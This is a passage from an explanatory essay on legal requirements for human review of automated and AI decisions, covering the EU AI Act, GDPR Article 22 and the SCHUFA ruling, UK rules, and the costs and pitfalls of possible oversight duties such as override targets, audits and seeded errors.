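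These requirements cover what the design must make possible. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to check every output, and an overseer could have all five abilities and still reverse right answers and accept wrong ones.

The part on automation bias is the weakest. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act requires only awareness of the bias, and that people can know about a bias and still have it. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment knew from a warning that their AI used gender and nationality, but they still discriminated. The Act names no other cognitive bias, not even algorithm aversion, although rejecting good advice can do as much damage as accepting bad advice.

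The Act also requires the provider to make awareness of automation bias possible, but the provider can't fully do this. The bias occurs at the *deployer*, the institution that uses the system and sets the workload, the deadlines and the penalties for disagreeing. The Act does require deployers to choose overseers with the necessary skills, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division of duties doesn't match the causes of the bias. They also expect the awareness rule to be hard to enforce, because an authority would have to show that a reviewer relied on the system too much, and for many decisions nobody can establish what the right answer was.

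Article 14 is more specific about identifying people from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each of them catches 60% of false matches and wrongly rejects 1% of true ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 16% of false matches get past both, but about 2% of true ones are rejected. If both miss the same false matches, for example because the photographs are blurry, up to 40% could get through. The Act lets national or EU law drop the second check for police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate, although a false match there can lead to an arrest.

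None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal justice, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

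Many older systems will stay exempt for longer. If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies of the unchanged system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. Products built on language models may lose the exemption sooner than a points checklist would, because developers often replace the models, but that depends on which changes count as significant.

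The same amendment weakened a duty that already applies. Organizations that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. They now have to "take measures to support" that understanding, but do not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

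This creates an incentive to add a reviewer who does very little. A bank whose software refuses a loan by itself needs one of Article 22's exceptions, but if a clerk approves the refusal, the bank can argue that the decision wasn't solely automated and that the article doesn't apply.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, limits that argument. SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders, gave a lender negative information about a woman known as OQ, and the lender then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

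The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases where the score was low. The Court was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank would be unable to, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court left the German court to determine whether national law provided a valid exception.

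Under the ruling, the more consistently banks follow a score, the more likely the score is to count legally as the decision, but the Court did not say how consistently they must follow it. Following the score in "almost all" cases does not show that bank staff were careless, because a careful clerk would also follow an accurate score most of the time. The reason for following the score matters little to the judgment, which is about who owes the applicant an explanation and a way to object.

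The case also involved one company selling a score to another, and the Court relied on the gap this created. The ruling's implications are less clear for a bank that builds its own model and has its own clerk approve the result.

A European Commission proposal would change Article 22 so that it is no longer a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the campaign group EDRi (2026). EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop that change. The Council announced an agreed position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the European Parliament still had to settle its own before the two could negotiate (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing Article 22 applies until they finish.

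### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, explains that new Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on February 5, 2026. Organizations may now generally make significant automated decisions, which Article 22 banned with narrow exceptions. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

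A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no *meaningful* human involvement. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains how organizations can tell whether a decision falls under these rules. The law firm Hogan Lovells reported that the consultation on the draft would close on May 29 and that the final version was expected in the summer.

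Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, a legal commentary, describes two conditions for a reviewer's involvement to count. The reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and must have the authority to change it. A manager who looks through job applications after the rejection emails have gone out would not meet the first condition. A clerk who needs a supervisor's permission to depart from the software might not meet the second.

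Both conditions rule out some sham reviews, but they concern the reviewer's position, not their judgment. Reviewer B in the earlier example could meet both and still lower accuracy from 95% to 91.5%.

### What happens when the law expects a reviewer

The ICO looked at how more than 30 employers used automated tools in recruitment. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, a law firm's summary, reports that employers often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight. A sample this small can't show how common the problem is across the country, but the finding suggests that many organizations either don't know the rules apply to them or think a nominal reviewer is enough. An ICO impact assessment (2026) also cites evidence that organizations are inconsistent in how they put meaningful human involvement into practice.

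The EDPS describes a similar problem in policing. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool called HART that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision on whether someone went into custody or a rehabilitation program, but they frequently followed the tool. Their having the final say is therefore poor evidence that they judged cases independently. Without figures for how often officers followed HART and how often it was right, we can't tell whether they were wrong to follow it.

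In other cases, the people meant to provide oversight had no authority in practice. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied. Polish employment advisers had formal authority, but some managers forbade them to use it.

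The failures in these cases differ, so a single rule would not fix them all. Ofqual's advisers needed power, and training would not have helped them. If the Durham officers had no way to tell which scores were wrong, giving them more power might not have helped.

### Green's argument

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules like these depend on people recognizing when an algorithm is wrong, which they mostly cannot do. The rules can also do harm, because the promise of human review makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency may then adopt a tool that it would otherwise have had to fix or abandon.

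The evidence on bail judges and hiring managers supports the first part of this argument, and so does the small share of testers who refused a coding agent's dangerous commands. But a minority of judges did better than their algorithm, and suppliers with a credit slider made better decisions about small private firms. People seem to lack a general ability to catch errors, but some can catch them when they know enough about the case. A law that requires review everywhere will therefore require it in many places where it doesn't work.

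The second part is harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems an agency would have rejected if it couldn't have promised human review. But the SCHUFA case shows how a nominal decision-maker can help a company avoid responsibility. SCHUFA could say that the banks decided, although the banks nearly always refused people with low scores. The EDPS warns that deployers may believe a decision isn't automated merely because a person makes the final choice, and recommends that they presume it is automated wherever staff rely heavily on the system.

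The problem should also get worse as systems become more accurate. Lawmakers had some warning of this. In an opinion quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier, the European Parliament noted that using a human in the loop as a corrective "is not feasible in all cases".

### What accuracy figures leave out

Defenders of these rules can reply that human review has purposes other than raising accuracy. It can give people someone to hold accountable, a way to contest a decision, and a way to stop a system that has gone wrong.

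Contestability is the best of these replies, and it can be illustrated with the earlier arithmetic. Suppose a system decides 10,000 benefit claims with 99% accuracy, and its 100 errors are all wrongful refusals. If Reviewer A checks every claim, they correct 60 errors but create 99, as in the earlier example. If they see only appeals, which come from 50 of the people wrongly refused and 100 of those rightly refused, they correct 30 errors and create one.

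Appeals work better because a third of the appealed decisions are wrong, compared with 1% of all decisions. The applicant may also bring a document that the system never had, which should help the reviewer catch more of the errors. OQ, for example, believed that some of SCHUFA's data about her was wrong. A clerk can check whether a debt has been paid without being better than a credit model at judging credit risk.

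Still, the other 50 people never appealed. Some may not have known they could, or may not have had time. People who benefit from an error have no reason to appeal. A right to contest a decision is also of little use to someone who can't find out what the decision was based on, so the explanation at stake in the SCHUFA case matters as much as the human intervention.

Using the power to halt a system doesn't require much skill at judging individual cases either. A supervisor who can't tell whether a particular refusal was right can still notice that refusals have jumped from 5% to 40% overnight. But the supervisor needs to see the totals, know what is normal and have permission to act. The EDPS cites the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of what can go wrong when people have to step in without that preparation. Its MCAS software sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, and pilots who knew little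 about the system hesitated or struggled to override it. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

Accountability is the least convincing reply. A named official gives the public someone to question and a court someone to summon. But if that official has 90 seconds per case and can't see how the system works, blaming them protects whoever bought the system and set the workload. The official also has a reason to follow the system's recommendations, because doing so can protect them from blame. Accountability requires someone who could have acted differently, and that is often a senior manager rather than the reviewer.

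So the replies don't really answer Green. They are good reasons to have an appeals office and someone with the power to switch the system off, but neither of those requires a person to approve every output.

### Eight possible duties

Lawmakers who want human review to improve decisions could give institutions more specific duties than providing a reviewer. The table compares eight possible duties. Most would have to fall on the deployer, which controls the reviewers' working conditions.

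| Duty | What it can detect | How people could game it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target override rate | Reviewers who almost never or almost always agree | Override harmless cases, or pick cases at random | Right answers spoiled |
| Recorded reasons | Facts the system lacks, and errors it keeps repeating | Choose the first reason on the list | Staff time |
| Minimum review time | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the file | Leave the file open and do something else | Delay, even in easy cases |
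| Seeded errors | The share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Plant obvious errors, or warn the staff | Making realistic errors and keeping them from doing harm |
| Audits of overrides and acceptances | Errors that reviewers fix, miss and create | Choose easy cases or friendly auditors | Experts' time |
| Independent first judgments | Whether the person would have reached the same answer alone | Enter a quick guess | Doing the work by hand |
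| Selective referral | Errors in unusual or uncertain cases | Refer only as many cases as suits the budget | Confident errors go unseen |
| Testing before use | A weak system, or reviewers who make a good one worse | Test easy cases with unhurried reviewers | A later start |

### Why a target override rate is a poor rule

A target override rate can force reviewers to override correct outputs, though it is tempting because software can calculate it automatically. Suppose a regulator decides that reviewers who override less than 5% of outputs aren't doing their job. If the system is 99% accurate, a reviewer with 10,000 cases has to override 500 of them, but only 100 are wrong. Even a reviewer who caught all 100 errors would have to override 400 correct outputs to reach the target, and accuracy would fall to 96%.

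The same target would be too low for a worse system. If the system were wrong in 20% of cases, a reviewer could meet the target by correcting 500 errors and leave 1,500 in place. The right number of overrides depends on how many errors the system makes and whether the reviewer can recognize them, and a regulator who already knew both would have little need for a target.

A target also changes what reviewers do. In the experiment with workers on Upwork, people whose reliance on AI was visible to an evaluator accepted its answers less often and became less accurate. The SCHUFA ruling could similarly lead a bank to tell clerks to override a few scores each month, to show that the score did not decide its loans. The easiest scores to override would be those where little money was at stake.

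A maximum override rate has the same defects in reverse, because reviewers would have to stop correcting errors once they reached it. This would matter most when the system had just started to fail.

The override rate is still useful as a reason to investigate. If two offices handle similar cases and one overrides 1% of outputs while the other overrides 15%, at least one of them is probably doing something wrong, and an auditor can look at the cases to find out which. But the rate has to be used only to prompt such investigations, because an office whose funding depends on it, or a clerk whose bonus does, has a reason to produce the expected number.

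### Reasons and review times

Written reasons for overrides can show a developer what the system lacks. If clerks keep writing that a benefits model doesn't account for a recent rule change, the developer can fix it. At the Chinese lender, overrides with long written comments tended to be more profitable, though officers may have written more about the cases they understood best.

The reason given for an override is weaker evidence that the particular override was sound. A doctor may promise to monitor a patient and not do it, and Kentucky judges could give a reason as short as "flight risk."

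A rule that requires reasons only for overrides also makes it easier to agree than to disagree. A fairer rule would also require reasons for a random sample of acceptances. If reviewers override 5% of 10,000 cases and take 30 seconds to write each reason, they would spend about four hours explaining overrides. Explaining the same number of acceptances would take another four hours, while explaining every decision would take 83 hours.

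A very short review time can prove that no real review took place, because nobody can read a ten-page file in two seconds. But a long review time does little to prove that one did. There is also little evidence that more time produces better overrides, since rushing had no significant effect on pathologists' accuracy.

A two-minute minimum per case would take 333 hours for 10,000 cases, and most of that time would go to cases where the system was right. It could also be dangerous in a hospital, as the treatment delays in Penn Medicine's trial showed. Limiting the number of cases per reviewer would be more sensible than timing each one. An employee with 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and an inspector can work that out without software. If the limit were lower than that, reviewers could deal quickly with easy cases and spend longer on hard ones.

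### Seeded errors and audits

Seeded errors are the most direct test of whether reviewers notice mistakes. In Anthropic's study of its coding agent, planted commands revealed a lack of attention that the overall approval rate could not have shown. Seeded errors would also help with the enforcement problem that Laux and Ruschemeier describe, because whoever plants an error knows the right answer.

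An office would need about 100 planted errors to measure a catch rate to within ten percentage points. But a system that is right 99% of the time makes only 100 errors in 10,000 outputs, so planting another 100 would double the number reviewers see. This might make them more alert than usual, which would make the measured catch rate too high.

The test also has to include outputs known to be correct, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Some settings don't allow this kind of test. A court can't use a fictional defendant in a live hearing, though it could ask judges to decide cases on paper.

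Audits use real cases instead. An expert who doesn't know what the system or the reviewer decided works out the right answer, then compares it with both decisions. The audit needs to cover acceptances as well as overrides. Suppose reviewers override 400 of 10,000 outputs, and auditors check 200 of those overrides and find that 120, or 60%, were right. An agency that checked only overrides would conclude that its reviewers were doing well.

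The auditors then check 200 of the 9,600 acceptances and find eight errors, or 4%. If these rates hold across all the cases, reviewers corrected 240 errors, missed 384 and changed 160 right answers to wrong ones. The catch rate is therefore about 38%, and review yields a net gain of only 80 correct decisions out of 10,000. Because the estimate of missed errors is based on only eight found in the sample, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to 60%. The auditors would have to check many more acceptances to narrow that range.

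There is good evidence that such audits find things that logs miss. They showed that doctors in Seoul were usually right to override warnings, while clinical officers in Nairobi were usually wrong to reject them. But the audits take a lot of expert time, and the experts often disagree. In bail cases, an auditor can catch an error in a defendant's criminal record but can't identify a needless detention, because no one can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

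### Independent judgments and selective referral

By asking reviewers to decide before they see the system's output, an institution can learn whether they have an opinion of their own. It can also measure how often they and the system would have disagreed, which an ordinary log doesn't record. The evidence that this improves decisions is mixed. In the trial with 70 American doctors, those who answered first did no better than those who saw the AI's analysis first.

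The main objection is cost, since the institution bought the system partly to avoid doing all the work by hand. It could instead collect independent judgments in a random 5% of cases. This would not protect most of the people affected, but it would let the institution notice if reviewers had stopped disagreeing with the system in the other 95%.

Selective referral sends a person only the cases where the system is most likely to be wrong. This can raise accuracy where checking everything would lower it, but it depends on the system identifying those cases correctly. The EDPS warns that systems often don't hand over control in unusual situations, even when they detect high uncertainty, unless someone has built in a way to do so. It gives the example of a welfare program that should call in a person when an applicant's income records conflict with the income they declared. A rule like that covers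 only problems someone anticipated, so to find other errors the institution would also have to check a random sample of the cases the system did not refer.

If software decides 9,000 routine loan applications and refers 1,000 to a clerk, the 9,000 are solely automated decisions. An EU lender would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR to make them. This requirement can push the lender toward having a clerk glance at all 10,000 applications, even if careful review of 1,000 would prevent more errors. Britain's newer rules would generally allow the automated decisions, provided that applicants could ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act seems to allow either full or selective review, because its oversight measures only have to match the system's risks, independence and context.

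### Testing before use

The other duties begin once the system is affecting people. A law could instead require an institution to show, before using the system, that its reviewers and the system make better decisions together than either does alone. If Green is right that the promise of oversight leads people to accept weak systems, the institution should have to prove that the oversight works before relying on it.

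The test needs three groups of similar cases. A person decides the first group alone, the system decides the second alone, and in the third a person reviews the system's output under normal working conditions. If the reviewed decisions are no more accurate than the system's own, the institution has no evidence that case-by-case review improves accuracy, although it may still need people to hear appeals. If people deciding alone are the most accurate, the institution should not use the system for these decisions.

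Shadow mode can supply the first two comparisons, but the third group needs either a trial or realistic past cases.

A test can also establish where the system should not operate. In a fatal 2016 crash, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. The EDPS concludes that a system should have safeguards that keep it from operating beyond its limits, even if operators know what those limits are. A lender could apply the same principle by blocking its model from recommending loans larger than any in its past data, instead of relying on an officer to notice them.

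Detecting a small difference in accuracy takes many cases. A test needs about 3,800 cases in each group to reliably distinguish 97% accuracy from 98%, more than a small court or clinic could collect in a reasonable time. Several institutions could pool their cases, or a regulator could run the test for them. But a pooled result may not hold in an office with heavier workloads or different applicants, and it no longer applies once the developer replaces the model.
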